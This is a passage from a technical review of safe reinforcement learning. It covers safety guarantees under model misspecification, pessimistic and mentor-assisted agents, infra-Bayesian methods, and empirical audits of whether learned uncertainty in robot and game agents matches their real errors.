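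A designer can make the budget stricter by ending the episode at any violation. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a version in which a violation leads to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. Even then, if each failure counts as 1 against the budget, nothing else counts and there is no discounting, a budget of 0.01 allows an average of up to 10 failures over 1,000 episodes of learning.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, prove the stronger result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state stays within its limits at every time step and the agent needs no resets. The agent starts in a region where it can remain safely and considers only plans that respect the limits and end in a safe region under every plausible model and every possible disturbance. From these plans, it selects one that would reach an informative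 state under at least one plausible model. If the real system follows the prediction, the agent reaches that state and learns from it; otherwise, it learns from the deviation where the model was wrong. It can replan before returning to the safe region, as long as a safe way back exists.

This method still needs a known smoothness bound, and it cannot discover safe policies that are disconnected from the ones it starts with. It also must replace Gaussian noise with noise that has a fixed maximum, because Gaussian noise will eventually exceed any limit. A robot that keeps its intended position 4 standard deviations from a wall, with fresh noise 60 times a second, would hit the wall about once every nine minutes. With bounded noise, the robot can stay clear indefinitely, but it has to leave room for the largest disturbance at every step, and the guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance exceeds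 the designer's chosen maximum.

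## Theory for agents whose models are all wrong

The safety proofs for learning agents require the true dynamics to be among the candidates the agent considers, for example within a Gaussian process's confidence bounds. If no candidate is true, the agent's stated uncertainty can shrink towards zero while its predictions stay badly wrong. Theorists have tried making the set of candidates large enough to contain the truth, and have also tried using models that leave part of the environment unspecified.

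### A braking model fitted at low speed

Suppose a robot needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, and its measurements have a random error of about 10 cm. The robot models stopping distance as a straight line, a + bv, and has only tested speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. The best-fitting line for those speeds is v − 0.46. Within the tested range, it is never more than about 8 cm from the true curve, which is less than the measurement error. At 4 m/s, the line predicts 3.5 m, but the robot needs 8 m.

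Bayes' rule gives a posterior over a and b. With a flat prior, its standard deviation for the predicted distance at 4 m/s shrinks as the low-speed tests accumulate:

| Tests at low speed | Predicted distance from 4 m/s | Posterior standard deviation | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.5 m | 10 cm | 4.5 m |
| 10,000 | 3.5 m | 1 cm | 4.5 m |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 m | 0.1 cm | 4.5 m |

Caution about models hardly helps. After 10,000 tests, applying CVaR over the posterior at τ = 0.05 lengthens the predicted distance by 2 cm.

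As Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, note, a posterior without the truth among its candidates settles on those with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. For a model p and true distribution p*, this is

Σ p*(z) log( p*(z)/p(z) )

where z runs over the possible observations. In the braking example, minimising it amounts to minimising the average squared error at the tested speeds. An error at 4 m/s carries no weight until the robot drives at 4 m/s.

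Testing the line on held-out low-speed data would reveal little, because its typical error there is 10.7 cm, compared with 10 cm for the true curve. With enough data, a plot of the line's errors against speed would show the curvature. But applying Bayes' rule only compares straight lines with one another, so it does not include this check.

### Hidden state, change and the agent's own influence

Adding a v² term would correct the braking model. In other cases even a perfectly flexible model fails, because no fixed rule maps the observed state and action to the next state.

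Hidden state is one reason all of an agent's models can be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching an obstacle that is out of view. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path, and the robot may have too little time to stop. Similarly, a posterior over models that use only the current camera image gives the same chance of meeting someone behind a corner whether or not the robot saw a person walk there a second ago. More data will not correct this. Adding memory helps only if it keeps the right facts. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely.

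Dynamics that change after training cause a different error. A posterior over fixed models treats old and new data as evidence about the same quantity. Suppose a robot takes an average of 2 m to stop from 2 m/s over 1,000 stops, and then worn tyres raise the distance to 3 m. After 100 more stops, its estimate is 2.09 m, with a standard deviation of 3 mm. The longer the robot worked before the change, the more slowly its estimate adapts. A designer can discount old data or include models of tyre wear, but must then decide in advance how quickly and in what ways the dynamics may change.

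The agent's own behaviour can also change the environment's dynamics. For example, a delivery robot might drive jerkily while it learns, so people keep 2 m away, and its model learns to predict that distance. The finished policy drives fast and smoothly and relies on that gap, but people come closer as they get used to the robot. The data were accurate for the policy that collected them. Retraining on newer data may not fix the problem, because each new policy can change people's behaviour again.

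If an agent is interacting with another learner, it may be impossible for both to have the truth among their candidate models. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain this with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. In that case, if both players learn well, at least one assumes something false. Finding a broad and natural class that contains a strategy that does well against all its members is an open problem.

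### The worst of the most probable world models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use very general world-models. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the entire history, so it can represent hidden variables, mechanical wear, and people who remember the robot. For example, the agent could consider every model that a computer can run within set limits on time and memory. It starts with a prior over these models and updates it by Bayes' rule.

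At each step, the agent ranks the models by posterior probability and adds them to a set in that order until their combined probability exceeds β (for example, 0.95). It then chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under the worst model in the set.

Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it also has a mentor, such as a human operator, who can choose an action for it. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. It lets the mentor choose if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is 0.

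Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over tends to 0. Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, μ the true environment, and μ_E a copy of μ in which all rewards are 0 once E has happened. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no data can make μ_E less probable relative to μ. If β is high enough to keep μ_E in the set, any action that would bring about E has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either avoids it or hands over. The probability that the agent never brings about E for the first time is at least

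1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E.

The designer does not have to describe E or even think of it. If the braking robot has never driven faster than 1.5 m/s, a sufficiently pessimistic version will not do so on its own, however well the straight line fits. The agent also avoids harmless novelties until the mentor has tried them.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ_E) is one in 100,000, a 95% guarantee needs β to be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long period first, which should raise the probability of μ and therefore of μ_E.

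The theorem also does not protect the robot from crashing on the shortcut. It defines an event by the history and the chosen action, and the robot has already driven the shortcut 20 times, so a chance crash there would not contradict the theorem.

The most important assumption is that the true environment is in the class. Cohen and Hutter consider this innocuous if the class contains every random process that a computer can simulate. But then no computer can calculate the posterior exactly, and they say the agent is tractable only when the class is very simple. The performance results are also asymptotic, so they don't bound how long the agent will take to match its mentor.

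Imitating the mentor would also be mostly safe, but Cohen and Hutter argue that a pessimistic agent can do better. In their example, the mentor flips a fair coin, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of ½, and the agent provably ends up choosing heads more than half the time. For realistic tasks, they argue only informally that people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% certain given what they have seen. That argument applies to an agent with β = 0.99, but the safety theorem may require β to be far closer to 1, and nobody has shown that an agent that cautious would still outperform a person.

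### Bounding the probability of harm

A related set of probable models can serve as a check on another agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues call each candidate model a theory and assume it gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. Their filter ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The filter rejects an action if any theory it kept puts the probability of harm above a chosen limit.

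If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. This guarantee holds even if the data depend on the agent's earlier actions.

On the shortcut, suppose there are three theories, with crash rates of 0, 1% and 10%, and that each has a prior probability of one third. After 20 clean runs the posterior looks like this:

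| Crash rate | Posterior probability | Share of the total down to this row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 51.6% | 100% |
| 1% | 42.2% | 45% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Averaging the theories gives a crash probability of about 1%. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/3, or 1.7%. All three theories therefore stay in the set, and the bound is 10%, which is the true rate. The 10% theory would drop out only after 34 runs in a row without a crash. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of that is 2.8%, which is within the permitted 5%.

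If the designer had listed only the rates 0 and 1%, the bound would never exceed 1%, even after hundreds of crashes. The posterior would settle on 1%, the listed rate closest to the truth. The guarantee therefore protects against uncertainty about which listed theory is true, but not against misspecification, where none of them is.

Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated choice among ten actions, in which a reward above a threshold ends the episode in an explosion. Small values of α prevented most explosions, but the filter then rejected nearly every action and the agent earned little. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the filter did about as well as averaging the theories. The test had 1,024 equally likely reward rules, so a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.00005, at the very cautious end of the range.

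Bengio and colleagues raise this excess caution as an open problem. However much data the agent has, some simple theory may fit it and still classify a harmless action as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but have no bound on how much excess caution would remain. Computing the posterior and searching it for cautious theories are also intractable for rich classes of theories. Neural networks could approximate both, but this could bring back model exploitation, because the agent might find actions whose danger the networks underestimate.

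### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A larger set of candidate models does not help an agent that cannot recover from its first mistake. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) defines a trap as a state that leaves the agent permanently worse off. If one of two actions leads to a trap and the agent does not know which, it cannot find out safely. She notes that episodic methods with random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

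Her agent can pass any decision to an advisor, and the theory specifies what the advisor has to be like. It must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. An advisor that meets both conditions is called sane. The agent has a list of N hypotheses, each describing the dynamics and the advisor's habits, and learns as follows:

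1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis according to its current probability and adopt the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check every remaining hypothesis. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the action is safe, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, let the advisor act, and learn from its choice and the result.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

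The guarantee limits regret, the reward lost compared with the optimal policy. With an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of decisions passed to the advisor grows no faster than about H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on regret grows 1,000-fold and the limit on decisions passed to the advisor grows about tenfold.

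The algorithm can run on a computer, since it only loops over a finite list. The guarantee is weak at realistic horizons, though. As a fraction of the maximum reward, the limit on regret is a constant times

( N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)/H )^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions and t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. With N = 100, ε = 0.1, A = 10, t = 9 and a constant of 1, the limit falls below 10% only when H is about 9 × 10¹⁸. At 60 decisions a second, that is 5 billion years. Actual regret may be far lower, as this is a worst-case bound.

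Kosoy argues that the agent should not always let the advisor act, because a sane advisor may still perform poorly. For example, if no action leads to a trap, an advisor that acts at random can be sane, and the agent can do much better by learning.

The assumption that the advisor is sane is harder to defend. Under this definition, an advisor is not sane if they accept a one-in-a-million risk of wrecking the machine to save a little time when a risk-free alternative exists. The conditions must also hold in every state, including states the advisor would never have entered. A driver who is safe at 50 km/h may be unable to take over a car at 150 km/h. The theory also requires the true dynamics to be on the finite list, so it handles irreversible mistakes but not misspecification.

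### Models that describe part of the environment

Infra-Bayesian decision theory weakens the requirement that some candidate model be completely true. A hypothesis gives each action a credal set of outcome distributions instead of a single one. For the braking robot, one hypothesis might be that the average stopping distance is between 0.4v² and 0.7v². This can be true even if the load changes daily and nobody knows the exact law. The actual distribution can be any in the set, can differ each time, and can depend on everything the agent has done.

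*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good model of its own movements and the objects it handles. But it can model people only with a set of distributions, because their behaviour may depend on earlier encounters with the robot.

The value of an action under a hypothesis is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. If V* is the value of the best action under the true hypothesis, regret over T rounds is

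T V* − expected total reward

This setting resembles a robust decision process, but the agent has to learn which constraints hold. It can have low regret without learning everything about its environment, because V* depends only on the constraints.

For decision problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T episodes is at most of order

H √(S³ A T)

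apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 states and 4 actions, and ignoring those factors and the constant, the average shortfall falls below 10% of the maximum return after about 400 million episodes. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret proportional to √T.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a simpler problem without states, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. A basic version works like this:

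1. Keep a region of combinations of action and outcome that count as possible, starting with an almost empty one.
2. If some action has no possible outcome in the region, choose it. Otherwise choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best.
3. Repeat the action for a block of rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

This gives regret of order T^(2/3). A refined version achieves √T, the best possible rate, and runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

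Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It scores a policy with total reward f by the lowest value of

λ E(f) + b

over a finite list of evaluators, each with its own probabilities, weight λ and constant b. When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent adds the expected reward from that course to b instead of forgetting it. This keeps a plan that was best in advance from looking worse merely because the agent has observed something it had planned for.

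In the main test, one of two actions produced a reward more often, but in risky worlds it occasionally brought a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent whose prior put that share at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The rate was 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage therefore came from not having to commit to a prior. Both kinds of agent had risky worlds among their hypotheses from the start, so the test does not show protection against a danger that the designer left out.

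Aryal and colleagues also tested an environment that responds to the agent's policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box containing $1. The agent correctly took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate. It was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had to plan for the predictor's reaction to its policy but did not have to learn it. The implementation handles only small problems without states.

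When only 1% of worlds were risky, worst-case reasoning gave the infra-Bayesian agent a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Appel and Kosoy's general answer to this problem is that several hypotheses can be true at once, some more specific than others, and an agent with low regret on all of them earns about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If "this action is safe" is a separate hypothesis and is true, such an agent will learn to rely on it.

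To learn this, however, the agent has to try the action. Kosoy and Pathak's basic algorithm treats an outcome as impossible until its averages show otherwise, so after 20 runs without a crash it would take the shortcut, like the robot with a fitted crash rate of 0. The algorithm can do this and still have low regret because a crash counts only as lost reward in one round or episode, after which the agent starts again.

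## Measurements of whether learned uncertainty matches real error

A safety proof that relies on an ensemble of neural networks holds only if the ensemble's uncertainty bounds contain the true dynamics. Training does not ensure this, so checking it requires comparing the estimated uncertainty with actual errors. Recent comparisons found large mismatches, and rescaling the uncertainty estimates corrected only some of them.

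### Ranking errors and stating their size

An uncertainty estimate can correctly rank a model's predictions from most to least reliable and still be badly wrong about the size of their errors. Suppose a model's predictions of a robot's position are off by about 2, 10 and 40 cm in three places, where the predicted standard deviations are 0.1, 0.5 and 2 cm. These standard deviations rank the three predictions correctly but are about 20 times too small.

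This may not matter if the estimate only serves as a penalty on reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form for agents that learn from a fixed dataset:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Some methods subtract a penalty λu from the reward, where u is the uncertainty estimate and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. If u is 20 times too small everywhere, making λ 20 times larger corrects the penalty. *MOPO* (2020), which introduced a well-known method of this kind, tested one version of u based on ensemble disagreement and another based on the networks' own predicted variance. Both did much better than no penalty.

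A single weight cannot correct uncertainty estimates that are wrong by different factors. If the stated standard deviations were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 cm for errors of 2, 10 and 40 cm, the ranking would still be perfect, but a weight of 20 would give penalties of only 2, 4 and 6. The theory behind MOPO also requires more than a correct ranking. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that the method has a provable lower bound on the true return, but the bound depends on the model's actual error, which is replaced in practice by a heuristic based on the ensemble.

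A safety limit needs correctly scaled uncertainty estimates from the start. If a planner keeps a robot two standard deviations from a wall and the stated standard deviation is 2 cm, the margin is 4 cm, which is too small for an error of 40 cm. The designer could tune the margin, but only by observing how often the robot hits the wall.

*UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of disagreement also differs between tasks. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) cuts simulated trajectories short when five prediction heads disagree too much, and at the same setting its threshold is 0.08 for one robot and 0.13 for another. These thresholds can help decide when to stop a simulation, but they do not give the size of the error in centimetres.

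Researchers usually measure ranking with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if ranking the predictions by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They measure scale with coverage, the share of errors that fall within the stated uncertainty. If errors are Gaussian and the scale is right, about 68% of them are within one standard deviation and about 95% within two.

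### Return distributions that contain false risks

Methods based on CVaR use the shape of a learned return distribution as well as its mean. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) checks this shape in agents that play MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The study covers 33 training runs on three games, with the distributional algorithms QR-DQN, C51 and IQN.

For each state, Prasad took the two actions with the highest mean return and calculated

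excess = average gap between their quantiles − gap between their means

Suppose action A always returns 6, and action B returns 2 or 10 with equal probability. The average gap between their quantiles is 4 and the gap between their means is 0, so the excess is 4, and a risk-averse agent may prefer A. If B returned 8 or 10 instead, both gaps would be 3 and the excess would be 0, because B is better at every quantile. A positive excess therefore means that neither action is better at every quantile, so risk aversion could change the decision in that state.

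The audit then works as follows:

1. Run the trained agent, collect 2,000 different states, and rank them by the excess in the learned distributions.
2. Pick 49 states from all parts of the ranking, and save complete copies of the game at each one.
3. For each of the two actions, restart the game from the saved copies 2,000 times, force the action, and let the agent play on.
4. Compare the excess in these actual returns with the learned excess.

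A predicted trade-off counts as refuted if it is larger than any value consistent with the actual returns at 95% confidence, and as confirmed if the actual excess is larger than sampling noise would produce.

| Algorithm | Runs | Refuted among the top 2% of predicted trade-offs, by game | Confirmed, all audited states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QR-DQN | 15 | 66% to 84% | 0 of 735 |
| C51 | 9 | 57% to 95% | 0 of 441 |
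| IQN | 9 | 40% to 79% | 0 of 441 |

The test can refute only large predictions, so the high refutation rates among the top 2% may partly reflect the size of those predictions. To check this, Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN run's predictions among its audited states and repeated the test. On average, the test refuted 81% of the strongest shuffled predictions and 79% of the strongest real ones. The agents did no better than chance at choosing which states to give their largest risk predictions.

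Prasad built a corridor to test whether the audit can detect risk, since an audit that can't would also produce the zeros in the last column. At each step, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a coin flip with the same mean and a known spread. The same audit of QR-DQN confirmed 143 of 147 states (97%), and the coin flip had no spread in the other four. The correlation between learned and actual excess was 0.92 in the corridor and close to 0 on MinAtar.

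The algorithm can therefore learn real risks when they are large and visible. MinAtar apparently contains few trade-offs above the audit's detection limit of about 0.07, but the agents' learned distributions show many. In some Breakout states, for example, the agent has already missed the ball and all 2,000 restarts give exactly the same return, yet the distributions for the two actions cross as if one were riskier. The audit provides much less evidence about missed dangers, which matter more for safety, than about false alarms like these, because the games had hardly any trade-offs to miss.

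Prasad also tested whether the learned CVaR at level 0.1 picks the safer action, using highly ranked states where the actual CVaRs clearly differed. In Breakout, QR-DQN's CVaR picked the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the higher mean. In Seaquest, the CVaR was right only 34% of the time and the mean 63%. In Asterix, the two were about equal. Each figure comes from only 27 to 35 states. Prasad found no way to tell from the agent alone whether its CVaR would help or mislead.

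Much of the false spread seems to come from training. When Prasad checked the same states with agents trained from other random seeds, those agents typically reproduced less than 4% of a strong predicted excess. Clements and colleagues had already explained that the spread of one network's quantiles includes errors in the quantiles themselves, so it overstates the environment's randomness when data are scarce. They propose using the covariance between the quantiles of two separately trained networks, because errors that only one network makes tend to cancel. In Prasad's tests, averaging five networks lowered the refutation rate in all three games, but the correlation between learned and actual excess never rose above 0.14.

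This audit tests return distributions, not dynamics models, and Prasad does not claim that the results carry over. The audit also needs a simulator that can restart thousands of times from the same state, and it is easy to get wrong. Prasad's first version copied the game's random-number generator with the game, so every restart played out identically and all predicted risk looked false. A later version used 200 restarts instead of 2,000 and seemed to confirm two-thirds of the predicted trade-offs, all of which were noise.

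### A quadruped's world model

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, directly measured the uncertainty of a dynamics model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model predicts the robot's joint movements and other body measurements from its recent history and actions. It has five prediction heads, and its developers, Li, Krause and Hutter, trained a policy with the heads' disagreement as a penalty. Singh tested their released model on ten 20-second recordings, which give 20 separate 400-step trajectories, and also trained new versions from scratch.

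Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 at a horizon of 100 steps (two seconds). Errors grow with time, so a simple step counter also ranks them, but disagreement ranked them better at every horizon tested from 8 steps onwards.

The ensemble's standard deviation was too small even at the first step. To contain 68% of the errors, it would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times larger at 100 steps and 42 times larger at 368 steps. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation. If the same factor of 31 applied to a robot's position and the ensemble gave a standard deviation of 1 cm, about a third of the errors would exceed 31 cm. A planner aiming for a 95% chance of safety might leave a margin of only 2 cm.

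One of several causes is that the five heads share one recurrent network, or trunk, which processes the history. Each ensemble member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. If the trunk loses information about the robot's motion, all five heads predict without it, and their agreement gives no information about the resulting error. When Singh trained five complete networks instead, the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps roughly halved. Together, these networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

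The released code also averages the heads' predictions and feeds the average back to all of them as the next input. Suppose one head predicts that a robot drifts 1 cm to the left at every step and another predicts that it drifts 1 cm to the right. If both start each step from their average, which is no drift, their predictions stay 1 cm either side of it, and the standard deviation is still 1 cm after 100 steps. If each continues from its own prediction, the standard deviation grows to 100 cm, as in the earlier example of the robot with uneven wheels.

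Rolling out the heads separately raised one-sigma coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%, about half of the target. On recordings withheld from training, even three complete networks, rolled out separately, reached only 48%. A likely reason is that all members of an ensemble can have the same error, as the straight-line braking models did.

Each head also predicts a variance of its own, which should represent the aleatoric uncertainty. Training drives it towards zero. The head draws a random prediction with mean μ and variance σ², and the loss is the squared distance from this draw to the observed value y. Its expected value is

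(μ − y)² + σ²

so the loss is lowest at σ = 0, however noisy the environment is. The Gaussian loss used by PETS avoids this because it divides the squared error by σ². On artificial data with known noise, the released loss gave a standard deviation 22 times too small, while the Gaussian loss got the level almost exactly right. This fault does not affect the penalty, which ignores the predicted variance. But the model's developers interpreted the low variance as a sign that the environment has little randomness, and Singh's derivation shows that it would be low in any case.

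The study covers one robot, one gait, flat ground and one small dataset. It trains no policy, so it does not measure how much the wrong scale would harm one. Singh also did not test the developers' policy-training procedure, in which each simulated robot follows a single head. The release does not record what data its model was trained on, so that data may include the test recordings. In the versions Singh trained, testing on training data made the scale look better than it was at 100 steps but made no clear difference at one step.

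### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar regions

The quadruped's model predicts physical measurements, so a planner can compare a predicted joint angle with the real one. In a latent world model, disagreement is measured in latent codes rather than physical quantities. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested in *Biased Dreams* whether this disagreement still reflects physical error over long rollouts.

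Researchers trained Dreamer-style models on four simulated control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move), with five random seeds per task. Each model had an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent code. The researchers selected ten familiar starting states, where the ensemble agreed most, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it agreed least. From each state they ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps, decoded the predicted body positions, and compared them with the positions the simulator produced under the same actions.

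Errors in body position grew during imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states, but disagreement did not. It stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, and in rollouts from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same low level. Predictions that used a new camera image at every step stayed accurate or became more accurate as images arrived, so the growing errors came from running the model without images.

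Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attraction towards familiar regions. Suppose a simulated cheetah falls onto its back, a posture that is rare in the training data. The transition network was trained mostly on sequences of normal running, so within a few steps it may predict codes that represent running again. The ensemble's predictions from those codes agree because it was trained on plenty of running data. Each step therefore looks reliable given the one before, even though the cheetah in the simulator is still on its back.

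The attraction toward familiar codes can also make a policy look better than it is. Late in training, the most familiar behaviour is often successful and earns high rewards. The rewards predicted in imagined rollouts were systematically higher than the simulator's rewards for the same actions. An agent that learns from such rollouts may therefore underestimate how much a stumble reduces reward, and a penalty on disagreement would do little to correct this once the rollout has returned to familiar codes.

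The evidence for the attraction is weaker than the evidence that error and disagreement diverge. It consists of two-dimensional plots of the models' codes, and Berger and colleagues describe it as qualitative. For comparison, an ensemble that predicted physical states became unstable and showed high disagreement when it started from an unfamiliar state, but it was a different model, tested on a different version of the cheetah task.

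Disagreement may also have fallen partly because of how the starting states were selected. States chosen for their extremely high disagreement tend to be followed by states with lower disagreement. This effect cannot explain the results from familiar starts, though. Those states had the lowest disagreement, so the effect should have made it rise afterwards, but it stayed low while the error grew.

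*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found a similar limit in another type of latent model, one that predicts the features a fixed image network extracts from camera frames. Disagreement among five predictors ranked their errors fairly well for actions from a policy trained on the task, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68, but the correlation was only 0.03 for random actions. Predictions also moved towards the training data, but the results did not establish the full pattern of attraction that Vakalis had specified in advance.

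Disagreement alone was a safer default than disagreement combined with a term for how far a state lies from the training data. Vakalis found that adding this term slightly improved the ranking in the model it was designed for but slightly worsened it in two other model families, lowering the correlation from 0.78 to 0.76 in one and from 0.42 to 0.39 in the other.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, try to keep a record of earlier uncertainty. Their model learns an amount of evidence S for each transition and calculates

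doubt = W/(W + S)

where W is a constant. With W = 2, an S of 198 gives a doubt of 1%, and an S of 2 gives 50%. Training reduces S wherever observed transitions do not support it. The agent then multiplies the values of (1 − doubt) along a rollout, after a small adjustment, and gives later predictions less weight as the product falls. One step with a doubt of 50% halves the weight of everything after it, even if the rollout then returns to familiar codes.

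In their tests, the doubt triggered an alarm before each of 20 falls, while the spread of the model's predictions triggered none. This approach addresses the unfamiliar starts in *Biased Dreams* better than the familiar ones, because if errors build up over many steps that each have ample evidence, the product stays close to 1 and the rollout keeps nearly its full weight.

### What recalibration repairs

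If an uncertainty estimate has the wrong scale, a designer can measure the errors on separate data and rescale the estimate. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee. In its simplest form, the designer divides each of n measured errors by the stated standard deviation and sorts the ratios. For 90% coverage and n = 99, the 90th smallest ratio becomes the multiplier for the standard deviation. The next error's ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged list, so it is at most the multiplier with probability at least 90%.

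Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds however bad the model is, but it requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the joint probabilities. Steps from one trajectory resemble each other, so Singh treats each episode as a single case. With n calibration episodes, coverage can exceed the target by up to 1/(n + 1), so at least nine episodes are needed to keep the excess within ten percentage points.

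Singh fitted a separate multiplier for the predicted standard deviation at each horizon, using nine of the quadruped's recordings and testing on the tenth, and repeated this until each recording had been the test case. One-sigma coverage was within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. Two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was 84%, so 16% of errors fell outside the predicted range, compared with an expected 5%. Rescaling made the predicted uncertainty match typical errors better, but it still understated the large errors, which are more frequent than in a Gaussian distribution and matter most for safety.

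The results were worse for models tested on episodes they had not trained on. Overall coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly right, but when Singh scored each multiplier separately on each held-out trajectory and horizon, only 72 of 180 results were close enough to the target. An average of 68% can combine 40% coverage on one trajectory with 96% on another, and the higher coverage does not help a robot on the first trajectory.

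Prasad tried a more flexible correction, which could replace the learned excess with any non-decreasing function of it. In the corridor with known risks, this removed all the refuted predictions and kept nearly all the real trade-offs. On MinAtar, it reduced the strongest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size. They then passed the test, but only because the corrected distributions no longer showed any real trade-off.

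Rescaling made the quadruped's disagreement more useful because it already ranked errors in nearly the right order. The MinAtar agents' predicted risks had almost no correlation with the real ones, and a correction that preserves the order of the predictions cannot fix a poor ranking. A designer should therefore check the ranking before adjusting the scale.

### Calibration for a different policy

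Changing the policy can ruin calibration even if the model and the robot stay the same. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this on 192 recorded transitions of a Franka robot arm picking, pushing and folding objects. A fixed latent model predicted features of the next camera image, and its errors were larger for large arm movements. They calibrated the model on samples that favoured small movements and tested it on samples that favoured large ones.

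With no shift from the calibration data, regions that should contain 90% of outcomes contained 90.2%. As the shift became stronger, coverage fell to 81.6%, 69.0% and then 55.0%. A planner can cause such a shift by itself, because it selects actions for their predicted reward, whether or not they resemble the calibration data.

Mittal and Gupta correct for the shift by giving each calibration error the weight

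w(s, a) = probability of (s, a) under the new policy / its probability under the old one

If the new policy makes large movements three times as often, errors on those movements count three times as much when choosing the multiplier. Coverage under the strongest shift returned to 91.0% with the exact weights and to 90.9% with weights estimated by a classifier that distinguished old cases from new ones without using their outcomes.

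Under the strongest shift, the correction left 500 calibration cases only as informative as about 73 unweighted ones, because a few cases carried most of the weight. Capping the weights at 5 raised this effective sample size but lowered coverage to 83.8%. The experiment reweighted a fixed set of transitions instead of running a new policy on the arm. The guarantee covers a single step, not a whole trajectory.

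If the new policy reaches a state that the old one never could, the weight has a denominator of zero, and no reweighting of the old errors can represent that state. The guarantee also requires the dynamics to stay the same, so it does not cover changes such as a worn wheel or a heavier load.

### Good averages and rare dangers

Standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. Suppose 1% of the states in the calibration data are dangerous, and a model's 95% intervals contain the true outcome in 96% of ordinary states and in none of the dangerous ones. Overall coverage is 0.99 × 96%, or about 95%, which meets the guarantee. If a new policy spends a fifth of its time in dangerous states, where the intervals still always miss, overall coverage falls to about 77%.

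Calibration data often come from competent behaviour, so they may include few failures. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates its error bounds on the same expert demonstrations that trained its models, on the grounds that these resemble the situations the planner will meet. That is reasonable for normal operation, but experts seldom demonstrate a skid or a fall. Errors on training data may also be smaller than errors on new data.

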